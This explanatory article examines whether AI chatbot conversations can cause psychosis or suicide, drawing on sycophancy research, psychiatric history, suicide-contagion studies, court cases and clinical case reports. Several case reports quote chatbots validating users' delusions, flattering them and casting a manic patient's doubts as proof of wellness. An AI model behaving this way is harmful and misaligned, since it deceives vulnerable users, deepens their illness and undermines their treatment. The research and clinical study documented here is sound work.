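# Can Conversation with an AI Cause Psychosis, Self-Harm or Other Serious Psychological Harm?

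## What is being claimed, and what would count as proof?

AI-associated psychosis is psychosis that begins or worsens in connection with the use of an AI chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that converses in ordinary language. The press calls it "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Reports of it multiplied in 2025, as did reports of people who harmed or killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Doctors, families and courts have argued since then about whether and how the conversations contributed to these outcomes.

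The same headlines cover claims of very different strength. Sometimes the evidence shows only that a person was using a chatbot when they fell ill. Sometimes it suggests that the chatbot made an illness worse. In other cases, a family or a doctor believes that the chatbot caused an illness that would not otherwise have occurred. A saved chat log can prove that the person was using a chatbot, but it is much harder to prove that they would have stayed well without it, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had never used it.

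### The conditions

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its symptoms are delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that have no outside source) and disorganised thought. It can occur in several illnesses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Clinicians call a person's first episode of psychosis "first-episode psychosis".

A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds against clear evidence and that their culture does not share. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR stresses that the belief does not yield to conflicting evidence, while the World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds the condition about culture. Someone who announces a mathematical discovery but drops it when a mathematician finds the error was mistaken, not delusional. Nor is a doctrine that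 a whole congregation accepts a delusion just because outsiders reject it. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that the word "hallucinations" can mislead, because engineers also use it for a chatbot's false statements, a usage unrelated to the clinical symptom.

Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy with little sleep, and it can include delusions. A manic person may spend whole nights talking to a chatbot for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

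Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, and NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, uses the term whatever the apparent purpose. *Self-harm & Suicide*, a guide from ACAMH, a British association for child mental health, also includes injury with or without intent to die. Thoughts, injuries and deaths are separate outcomes, so evidence that a chatbot deepened someone's suicidal thoughts is not by itself evidence that chatbots cause deaths.

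### Why a chatbot tends to agree

A chatbot runs on a language model. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text to predict how a passage is likely to continue, and its replies are continuations of this kind. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) explains that these replies can read as coherent, empathic or authoritative without resting on comprehension or verified facts. Developers then train the model further to shape the manner of its replies. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. When the scores derive from people's judgements, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If people rate an answer higher because it agrees with them, training rewards agreement, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*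 (2026) explains mathematically how optimising the model for high scores can magnify this bias. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later, because the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

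Human approval encourages models to agree with users less strongly than people often suppose. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in three large collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer in a pair more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the difference was often largest where the user was right. The researchers found that automated judges can also encourage agreement. When they trained a small model on scoring instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness or empathy, it agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

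### From a hypothesis to hospital records

The idea that chatbots might feed delusions predates the reports. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial on it in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He reasoned that using a chatbot feels like talking to a person, although the user knows that no person is there, and that this conflict might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to the summary of the editorial in *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), he also thought that the systems' technical complexity leaves room for paranoid explanations of how they work. Østergaard had no patients to describe. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says the concern came from a "gut feeling" after trying the programs. Dolan (2025) recalls in *ChatGPT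 psychosis?* that it sounded speculative at the time.

The first cases came from journalists. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues drew 17 from news articles published between April and June 2025, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported; the version of their paper that later appeared in a medical journal covered 20. The stories followed a similar pattern, in which everyday use gradually gave way to talk of spiritual awakening, a conscious machine or mutual love. But a reporter cannot examine a patient, and may never learn of a relative with schizophrenia or an earlier untreated episode. Østergaard, who had by then heard from many users and relatives, told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it.

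Østergaard's group then searched Danish psychiatric notes and identified 38 patients whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed, and in October 2026 a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee found 28 cases of AI-associated psychosis among 215,712 patients, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users. Some clinicians are still surprised by how few such patients they see. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of them after reading the news, but he reports in Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that it never came.

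### The dispute over the name and the diagnosis

Psychiatrists object to both halves of the phrase "AI psychosis". James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told *WIRED* in September 2025 that "psychosis is a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better, as quoted in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post on a linguists' mailing list. The objection to "psychosis" is that most reported patients have delusions and few other symptoms. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that the cases Morrin's team analysed showed clear signs of delusional belief but not the hallucinations or disordered thought of a chronic psychotic illness. Many researchers therefore write "AI-associated delusions", which is more exact, though "AI psychosis" is not strictly wrong, since delusions alone can amount to psychosis.

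The other objection is that putting "AI" in front implies that the chatbot caused the illness. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated" for this reason. Torous also complains that any case involving AI now gets the label, which makes it hard to pick out the people whom a chatbot may really have made ill.

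Whether the condition deserves its own diagnosis is a separate question, and Au Yeung and colleagues give arguments on both sides. Supporters expect a diagnosis to prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use, just as the recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to harmful gaming. They also expect it to give researchers common criteria, let regulators record harms as they record the side effects of drugs, and put pressure on developers. They can also point to features that look new. Some chatbot users reportedly hand over their decisions willingly, whereas a patient with classical psychosis may feel that an alien force controls their thoughts. These users withdraw from people but socialise intensely with a machine, unlike patients with schizophrenia, who often lose interest in company. Most importantly, the chatbot contributes to the delusion by adding detail with each reply.

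Opponents reply that existing psychiatric diagnoses can already cover such patients. A doctor can record chatbot use as a stressor that helped bring on an episode, and ICD-11 already includes acute and transient psychotic disorder. A new label could stigmatize patients and draw attention away from mania, eating disorders or obsessive reassurance-seeking, which chatbots may also worsen. People could also learn the label online or from a chatbot and interpret their own experiences through it, which might change the condition it describes. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use the term only as a descriptive label and do not propose a new syndrome.

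For now, the opponents of a new diagnosis have the stronger argument. The supposedly distinctive features come from the same press and case reports that may not be representative, since editors are more likely to print a story about a man in love with a machine than one about an ordinary relapse. Researchers need an agreed definition of a case before they can count cases, but they can adopt one without declaring a new disease. A new diagnosis also would not establish whether AI conversations cause the condition, because many psychiatric diagnoses describe conditions whose causes are unknown.

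### One patient, several explanations

Torous and two colleagues have proposed sorting cases by the role the chatbot played. An invented case shows how hard this can be. Daniel, a 29-year-old translator who has never seen a psychiatrist, spends most nights for a month talking with a chatbot and sleeps three hours a night. By the end of the month, he is certain that the program is conscious and has chosen him to deliver a message to the world, and his sister takes him to hospital.

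Daniel may already have been becoming manic, and his long nights with the chatbot may have been a symptom of the mania rather than its cause. Sarma describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers when mania sets in. The showers are an early sign of the episode and don't cause it.

The chatbot may be the object of the delusion, meaning that the false belief is about it. If Daniel was developing schizophrenia, he might have fixed on his neighbours or the television instead, and taking the chatbot away would probably not have stopped the illness. The object of a delusion may or may not be its cause, and a chatbot can also worsen a delusion that is about it.

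Suppose instead that Daniel had already suspected his colleagues of spying on him for a year and had told nobody. The chatbot agreed that their behaviour was strange, kept him awake and developed his suspicion into a story. In this case the chatbot was an amplifier, meaning that it worsened symptoms he already had. Sarma adds a variant in which the episode would have happened anyway, but the chatbot made it happen sooner.

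Finally, the chatbot may be a catalyst, which sets off new symptoms. In that case, Daniel was well and would have stayed well if he had never opened the program. Torous considers this very rare and hard to prove. His typology also includes the co-author, a chatbot that encourages risky acts through a story it develops with the user.

All of these histories could lead to the same notes on the night of admission. The absence of a psychiatric record does not distinguish them either, although researchers often treat it as a sign that the chatbot was a catalyst. Every first episode of psychosis happens to someone who has not been psychotic before, and first episodes happened long before chatbots existed. To call the chatbot a catalyst in the strict sense, a doctor has to judge what would have happened to Daniel without it. The same judgement is necessary after a suicide, where a chatbot may have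 been merely present, may have deepened existing despair, or may have led to a death that would not otherwise have happened.

### Vulnerability and trigger

Calling psychosis a disease of the brain is roughly right, but it does not rule out words on a screen as a cause, though people often argue that it does. *Understanding Psychosis*, a brochure from the US National Institute of Mental Health, states that psychosis has no single cause and appears to result from a combination of genetic risk, differences in brain development and exposure to stressors or trauma. Psychiatrists call this the stress-vulnerability model. In this model, vulnerability varies from person to person, stress varies over time, and illness begins when the two together pass a threshold.

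A vulnerability and a trigger can both be necessary for an illness. When a person with a peanut allergy eats a peanut and falls ill, both the allergy and the peanut are necessary causes, even though most people can eat peanuts safely. Similarly, the fact that most chatbot users stay well shows that chatbot use is not sufficient for psychosis, but leaves open whether it can trigger psychosis in a vulnerable person. The shares of cases attributed to each cause also don't have to add up to 100 per cent. If a hundred patients each needed both a vulnerability and a trigger to fall ill, removing either one would have prevented all hundred cases.

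The model also limits the claim. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would set off psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure. Torous notes that even in cases where a chatbot was the apparent catalyst, people were often staying up all night and cutting themselves off from others, which can by itself push a predisposed person into psychosis. If lost sleep caused the psychosis, an absorbing video game might have done the same. A full account has to separate the effect of what the chatbot wrote from the effect of the time spent using it.

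### What would support a causal claim

Augustin and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Several kinds of evidence could strengthen or weaken the claim, but each has a typical limitation.

A cause must precede its effect, so the first thing to establish is timing. Chat logs are unusually helpful because they record whether a strange idea appeared first in the user's messages or in the chatbot's. If the delusion was already complete in the user's first message, the chatbot did not create it. If the idea appeared first in the chatbot's messages, that proves less, because psychosis can build up for months before anyone notices. Early symptoms may also drive a person to the chatbot, which then makes the symptoms worse. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this two-way path plausible.

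If chatbots cause illness, it should be more common among heavier users. Hudon and Stip call for studies that follow people over time to measure this dose-response relationship. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether heavy use caused the illness, because mania increases the hours a person spends on almost everything. Researchers would have to record use while the participants were still well.

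Doctors test whether a drug is causing a symptom by withdrawing it, watching whether the symptom fades, and noting whether it returns if the patient takes the drug again. This test rarely gives a clear answer for chatbots, because a patient who enters hospital may lose the chatbot, regain sleep and start antipsychotic medication within a day or two, and any of these could explain an improvement. In the first published clinical case of new-onset AI-associated psychosis, the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotics. If a patient does not recover after giving up the chatbot, it could still have triggered the illness, since an illness can continue after its trigger is gone.

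A comparison group can help show whether an outcome is more common among chatbot users than among similar people who don't use chatbots. Single cases can't show this because they don't include the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a population whether or not the suspected cause is present. How common chatbot use is also matters. If a clinic admits ten young people with a first psychosis and all ten are heavy chatbot users, that is weak evidence of harm when nine in ten people their age in the town are heavy users too. Published cases lack this context because journalists and doctors hear the dramatic stories, while nobody counts the intensive users who come to no harm. A good comparison must also deal with confounding, where something else, such as loneliness or insomnia, leads to both chatbot use and illness. Even then, it yields only averages. If a fair comparison found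 that users became psychotic at twice the rate of similar non-users, about half of the cases among users would be due to chatbot use, but researchers couldn't tell from the figures which cases those were.

Researchers can deal with confounding by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. No ethics committee would let them try to induce psychosis in volunteers, but they can measure smaller changes in thought, mood and brain activity, as Østergaard has proposed alongside clinical case reports and interviews with patients. Such experiments could show that a chatbot's agreement shifts belief, but not that the same shift, repeated for weeks in a vulnerable person, ends in psychosis. A trial that gave some users a less agreeable chatbot and then compared rates of psychiatric crisis would come closer to answering the question, and would be easier to defend because it aims to prevent harm.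 It would need an enormous number of participants because the outcome is so rare.

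## Could words cause such harm before there were chatbots?

Long before computers existed, psychiatrists described delusions that pass from one person to another. Suicide researchers have studied the effects of news stories for about fifty years. Their findings are evidence on whether language can help bring on psychosis or suicide. If words from relatives, partners and reporters had never had this effect, there would be little reason to expect it from a chatbot.

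### Delusions that pass between people

Folie à deux (French for "madness of two"), also called shared psychotic disorder, is a condition in which a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion on to someone close to them. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* summarises the original account, which Lasègue and Falret published in France in 1877. In that account, the first person, called the inducer, was more intelligent and dominant than the second. The pair lived closely together with little outside company, and the delusion was about something that could conceivably happen. The second person had seemed mentally sound before adopting the delusion, and usually gave it up soon after moving away from the inducer.

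If that account is accurate, the inducer was a catalyst in the strict sense, because the second person would otherwise have stayed well. Recovery after separation supports this, but only weakly where separation also involved admission to hospital.

Later case reports support the role of isolation more firmly than the idea that the second person was of sound mind. *Folie À Trois*, a report on a patient who shared delusions with her sister and with another patient on her ward, names social isolation as the most important risk factor. It also cites a review of cases published between 1942 and 1993, in which 90.2 per cent of the pairs came from the same nuclear family. These pairs were split about evenly among married couples, siblings, and parents with children, so roughly two-thirds were blood relatives. The second person may therefore have shared some of the inducer's inherited vulnerability,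 a possibility that *Folie à Deux in the Setting of COVID-19 Quarantine* also raises. Shared genes cannot explain the cases in married couples, but people who have a psychiatric illness themselves also seem more likely to adopt someone else's delusion.

The exposure is usually long, because most of these pairs share a home. *Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026) describes a Hungarian case in which a woman of 68 and her son of 38, who lived together in rural isolation, shared delusions about their bodies, refused solid food and lost weight. The mother had a psychiatric history going back to 2005. Nobody knows how often people who live with a deluded relative come to share the delusion, because doctors treat few such pairs and case reports leave out the many people who never do.

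Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an essay on a psychiatrist's blog, suggests that the second person acquires the belief much as people acquire ordinary beliefs. Most people rely on those around them to tell them which ideas are absurd, and someone with only one companion can rely only on that companion. On this view, the second person should have fewer symptoms of psychosis apart from the delusion. The essay likens an isolated chatbot user to the second person.

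### Stressful events before a first psychosis

Folie à deux is rare, but researchers have looked for psychological triggers in much larger groups of patients. *Threatening Life Events and Difficulties and Psychotic Disorder* compared 253 people with psychosis and 301 people without it in south London. In the year before the illness began, 48.6 per cent of the patients had experienced at least one seriously threatening event, compared with 21.5 per cent of the comparison group. After adjustment for age, ethnicity and other differences, the odds of psychosis were about 3.5 times as high among people who had experienced such an event as among those who had not. The odds were 2.7 times as high after one event and 4.9 times as high after two, although the estimates for several events were imprecise.

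Other studies differ widely on the size of the link. *The Maudsley environmental risk score for psychosis* cites a meta-analysis that combined the results of 13 studies and put the odds at 3.19 times as high, but notes that most of those studies were small and of low quality. A newer estimate, in *The Translational Future of Stress Neurobiology and Psychosis Vulnerability*, is 5.34. But *Life events and psychosis*, which covered India, Nigeria and Trinidad and Tobago, found no clear link overall. Its estimate was 1.19, with a margin of error from 0.62 to 2.28, and in Trinidad and Tobago people who had experienced more events had lower odds of psychosis.

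Early symptoms may bring on stressful events, as when someone loses a job or a partner because of an illness not yet diagnosed. Patients may also search their memories harder for an explanation than healthy people do. In 2023, *Stressful life events and relapse of psychosis* (Bhattacharyya, Schoeler and colleagues) still described the extent to which stressful events cause relapses as unclear.

Even if the link is wholly causal, such events rarely produce psychosis by themselves. According to *Stress, Environment and Early Psychosis*, about 40 per cent of people experience a major stressful event each year, and very few become psychotic. Suppose that 2 in every 10,000 people without such an event become psychotic in a given year. If the event triples that risk, 6 in every 10,000 people who experience it would become psychotic and 9,994 would not. The effect is also not known to be quick.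 Researchers have counted events over periods from three months to 3.6 years before onset, and later work did not support an early finding that events cluster in the last three weeks.

These events include assaults, bereavements, divorces and money troubles, and most are not conversations. But some harm a person only through what they learn, such as news of a death over the phone. The studies therefore make it plausible that a purely psychological event can help bring on psychosis. They give weaker support to the idea that a pleasant conversation could do so, unless it leads to a real loss, such as the end of a marriage.

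### Critical families and relapse

The research that comes closest to measuring everyday talk began in London in the 1950s. According to *Measuring emotions*, George Brown, Morris Carstairs and their colleagues at the Medical Research Council's Social Psychiatry Unit found that patients with schizophrenia who left hospital to live with their families did worse, and relapsed more often, than those who moved into independent accommodation. *Expressed emotion of caregivers among schizophrenic patients visiting Jimma University Medical Center* reports that about 50 per cent of patients living with a spouse or parents returned to hospital at least once, compared with 30 per cent of those living alone.

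Researchers attributed the difference to "expressed emotion", their term for criticism, hostility and emotional over-involvement in how a relative talks to or about the patient. They can rate it from five minutes of a relative's speech. *High Expressed Emotion (HEE), Assessed Using the Five-Minute Speech Sample (FMSS)* (Mazza, Formica and colleagues, 2022) examined whether this short test predicts relapse in schizophrenia and depression, but had only six studies to combine, with 297 people in total. In bipolar disorder, the link with relapse may depend on the kind of episode. *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder*, a 2026 review, describes one study in which the odds of a new depressive episode were 5.39 times as high in families with high expressed emotion, but there was no such link for manic episodes.

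An ill person can also make a family more critical. *Schizophrenia in a member of the family* treats expressed emotion as a pattern of interaction between patient and relatives, and reports that it falls after the patient leaves hospital and then slowly rises again. Some of the association between expressed emotion and relapse may therefore arise because patients who are already getting worse are harder to live with.

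All the patients in this research were already ill, and most heard the same relatives every day for months or years. At most, it shows that talk can worsen an existing illness or bring on another episode. The relatives' criticism is also close to the opposite of sycophancy, a chatbot's typical fault. The parallel with over-involvement is harder to dismiss. Very warm relatives also tend to be over-involved, so warmth is not a reliable sign of a safe household. It is an open question whether a chatbot's constant attention affects patients as an over-involved relative does.

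### Group trainings and meditation retreats

Psychiatrists have also reported crises after much shorter exposures. In 1977, Glass, Kirsch and Parris described in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* five people who became psychotic after Erhard Seminars Training, or est, a course in which a trainer confronted a large audience over two weekends. Only one of the five had a history that suggested serious emotional problems, so the trainer's words may have harmed healthy people, but the report had no comparison group and can't establish that. Tens of thousands of people had taken the course by then, and some of them would have had a first episode within weeks by coincidence. The long days and little rest could also unsettle someone, whatever the trainer said.

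The evidence on meditation has similar gaps. For *The Varieties of Contemplative Experience* (2017), Lindahl, Britton and colleagues interviewed Buddhist meditators about distressing experiences connected with their practice. They deliberately looked for people who had had them, so the interviews cannot show how common such experiences are. Retreats are also a poor test of whether words cause harm, because participants may spend most of the time in silence. If a retreat does trigger psychosis, participants' lost sleep and separation from their usual company are at least as likely to be the cause as anything a teacher said.

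### News of suicides and stories of recovery

The evidence on suicide is stronger, because researchers can compare the number of deaths before and after a well-known event. They call a rise in suicides after media coverage the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel, which reportedly led young men to imitate its hero's suicide. The best estimate of its size comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues. In 14 studies of celebrity suicides, deaths by suicide in the general population rose by 13 per cent, typically over the following four weeks. The paper compares this with a 6 per cent rise associated with the global financial crisis, though over a longer period.

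When the media reported the method of a celebrity's suicide, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent. This strengthens the case for a causal effect, because a recession or a hard winter might raise the number of suicides but would not be expected to shift them towards the method in the news. Total suicides rose too, so the increase cannot consist only of people who would otherwise have died by another method, though some may have. Suicides rose more after the deaths of entertainers (17 per cent) than after those of other celebrities (8 per cent), which fits the idea that people are most affected by someone they identify with.

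Coverage of suicide in general showed no clear effect of this kind. In five studies, each additional article was associated with a 0.2 per cent rise in suicides, too small to distinguish from no change. These studies mixed harmful stories with harmless and helpful ones, so they don't rule out harm from particular kinds of coverage.

The 13 per cent figure has weaknesses. Results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, which would make the true figure lower. When the researchers added studies of poorer quality, the rise was 10 per cent. Population figures also don't show whether the people who died had seen the coverage. Studies of individuals suggest that coverage mainly affects people who are already vulnerable, since mood worsened and suicidal thoughts increased most in those who had considered suicide before. Exposure may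 amount to a few minutes of reading or viewing, repeated over days or weeks.

Words can also reduce suicidal thoughts, and here the evidence comes from randomised trials. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself when three boys talk him out of it. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combined trials in which some participants read or watched a story about a person who coped with a suicidal crisis, while others saw something unrelated to suicide. Six trials provided results for 569 vulnerable people. Those who saw the story had slightly less suicidal ideation afterwards, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the average person in that group scored lower than roughly 59 per cent of the comparison group.

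The effect was small, and the trials followed people for four weeks at most. They measured thoughts about suicide rather than deaths, and found no clear change in willingness to seek help. Still, because people were assigned at random, the stories very probably caused the difference. A single short story changed vulnerable people's thoughts about suicide, which makes it harder to argue that a long conversation could not.

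### Two criminal cases

Courts have had to decide whether one person's words caused another's death. The best-known case is that of Michelle Carter, who was 17 when her boyfriend Conrad Roy, aged 18, killed himself in Massachusetts in July 2014. They had met in 2012 but rarely saw each other, and communicated almost entirely by text message and phone. Roy had depression and had attempted suicide several times, but had stopped or sought help each time. Carter at first urged him to get treatment. In the weeks before his death, she pressed him to kill himself, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to do it.

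The trial judge found that Carter's conduct from 30 June to 12 July was reckless but did not cause Roy's death. Roy had researched and prepared the attempt himself. But during the attempt he became frightened and stopped, as he had before. Carter, who was on the phone, told him to continue, and he did. She then listened without calling for help. The judge held that this instruction, together with her failure to act, did cause the death. He convicted her of involuntary manslaughter.

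In *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the conviction on the ground that Carter had overpowered Roy's will at that moment. The calls were not recorded, and the main evidence for the instruction was a message Carter sent to a friend two months later, which other messages and phone records supported.

The judge also said that it made no difference whether Roy might have killed himself later. A court decides who caused a particular death, so it can convict someone even if the victim would probably have died by suicide within the year. A researcher who wants to know how many lives a safer chatbot would save has to consider whether some of those people would have died anyway. For the same reason, a verdict against a chatbot company in one of the pending suicide lawsuits would not establish how many users would otherwise have lived.

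Massachusetts judges considered whether words could cause suicide long before text messages existed. In 1816, a prisoner stood trial for murder after repeatedly urging the man in the next cell to kill himself. The judge instructed the jury that advice alone could amount to homicide, but the jury acquitted him.

William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, sought out suicidal strangers online. He posed as a suicidal young woman, promised to die too, and encouraged Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old in England, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old student in Canada, to kill themselves. Both had posted about suicide on websites before he contacted them, and Drybrough had been ill for many years. His contact with Drybrough lasted about four weeks in 2005, and with Kajouji less than a week in 2008. Four days before he died, Drybrough wrote that he still hoped things might change. Kajouji kept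 to her own plan, though Melchert-Dinkel repeatedly tried to change it.

A trial court convicted him of advising and encouraging both suicides. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the convictions, in a decision reproduced in FindLaw's *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel*. The court struck down the state's bans on "advising" and "encouraging" suicide as violations of free speech, partly because neither word requires a direct causal connection to a death. It kept the ban on "assisting", and held that speech alone can count as assisting if it gives a particular person what they need to carry out the act. One justice disagreed, arguing that assistance requires something more concrete than speech. The following year, the state's appeals court upheld a new conviction for Drybrough's death and overturned the one concerning Kajouji. According to KROC News' *Appeals Court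 Splits In Minnesota Assisted Suicide Case*, the court ruled differently because he had given detailed instructions to Drybrough but no specific ones to Kajouji.

Massachusetts courts found a causal link in a command to someone who was wavering in the middle of a suicide attempt, and Minnesota courts found one in practical information. Neither state's courts held that weeks of encouragement were enough. These are legal conclusions, not measurements, and they depend on rules about proof and free speech. All three victims were suicidal before the decisive words, so the cases offer no example of words that made a well person suicidal.

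### What a chatbot would have to share with these cases

A chatbot could pass on a delusion as an inducer does only if it provided most of a person's company for a long time and the person trusted what it wrote. Unlike an inducer, a chatbot has no illness and no delusion of its own to defend, so it would have to introduce false ideas in some other way or strengthen ones the user already has. It would need less influence to worsen an existing psychosis, since a patient may relapse under ordinary family strain.

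For suicide, the contact could be much shorter, provided the user was already at risk. A chatbot would resemble harmful news coverage if it made suicide seem normal or supplied practical information. It would resemble Carter only if the user was attached to it and it pressed them to continue during a crisis. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can reply to a frightened person at any hour, so it could also do what Carter failed to do and urge them to stop and get help.

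The human evidence gives little reason to expect that a brief, ordinary exchange would make a healthy person psychotic or suicidal. The possible exceptions are the second person in some cases of folie à deux and a few participants in courses such as est, but there is little evidence that these people were healthy beforehand. A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. Coverage of celebrity suicides leaves almost everyone who sees it unharmed, but a 13 per cent rise in suicides across a large country means many additional deaths.

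## What do the documented cases of psychosis show?

Psychiatrists can rarely recover what people said to a patient who developed a shared delusion or relapsed while living with a critical family. They can often read what a chatbot said, because the program saves the conversation. The record shows what the chatbot wrote and when, but not whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway, and four published clinical reports do not settle that question.

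### Two patients and the same reassurance

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood well how language models work. She took an antidepressant for depression and anxiety, and the stimulant methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She had never been psychotic or manic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After a long stretch on call had left her badly sleep-deprived, she started using GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. She asked it everyday questions, and also whether her brother had left an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

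Over another sleepless night she gave the chatbot details about her brother and urged it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

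Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant. She returned to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and talked with it at length. Three months after the first episode, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the antipsychotic her psychiatrist had stopped.

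Her antipsychotic, stimulant and sleep all changed at about the same time as her chatbot use, so the relapse does not show that the chatbot was to blame. It is evidence against a large role for the chatbot, because by then she was using a newer ChatGPT model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues report that these delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

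They are more confident about the first episode, and conclude from the logs that the chatbot helped the delusion to form. That seems right, provided "helped" isn't read too strongly. The idea of a hidden digital brother appears to have been hers, and the chatbot gave her reasons to believe it on a night when stimulants and lack of sleep had already put her at risk.

The psychiatrists suggest that knowing more about AI might protect users. A published letter, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, objects to that emphasis. The patient's expertise is also a reason to doubt that such knowledge would be enough.

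*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a single event. Over the following week he became euphoric, talked fast and slept about five hours in total over six nights. He spent much of the time with ChatGPT, trying to make sense of his drug experience. He came to believe that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study its link with AI, and the chatbot corroborated his delusions.

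He later gave his doctors a transcript of the conversation. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one of the chatbot's replies was "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." When he asked what mania was, it wrote that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care", and so treated his question as evidence that he was well. Once he was in hospital, it suggested that other people were mistaking an awakening for an illness. The transcript also contains sound advice, such as to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

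In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said that the chatbot's advice had influenced him. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he accepted the drug, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. His sleep returned to normal within two weeks, and his grandiose ideas faded. He then spent six weeks in a private unit, where he was still mildly manic at first. He refused olanzapine again there and recovered without it. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

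Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause, and the timeline supports this, since the mania followed the drug use within days. The man was also under stress from work, gambling debts and a parent's death. There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment than that it affected the onset of his illness. But manic patients often refuse medication, and he refused it a second time, weeks after his care plan had restricted his use of ChatGPT. The chatbot's advice was probably one reason for the first refusal, but he might well have refused without it.

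### Two teenagers

In the next two cases, the illness and the heavy chatbot use began in opposite orders.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a fast heartbeat and a slight fever. She believed that she had special powers or importance and that others could hear her thoughts, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. After confiscating her phone, her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

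Doctors searched extensively for a physical cause and found none. Olanzapine, a short course of sedatives and intensive treatment at home cleared her manic symptoms in three weeks. About two months after she first came to hospital, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

The chatbot use came first, but the girl also had a family history of mood disorder, earlier depressive symptoms with suicidal thoughts, and a history of being bullied. She was facing academic pressure and romantic rejection, was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and probably had a virus. The later depression suggests an underlying bipolar illness that could have appeared eventually without the chatbot. Aquilina therefore treats the chatbot as something that may, together with other risks, help start or prolong an illness.

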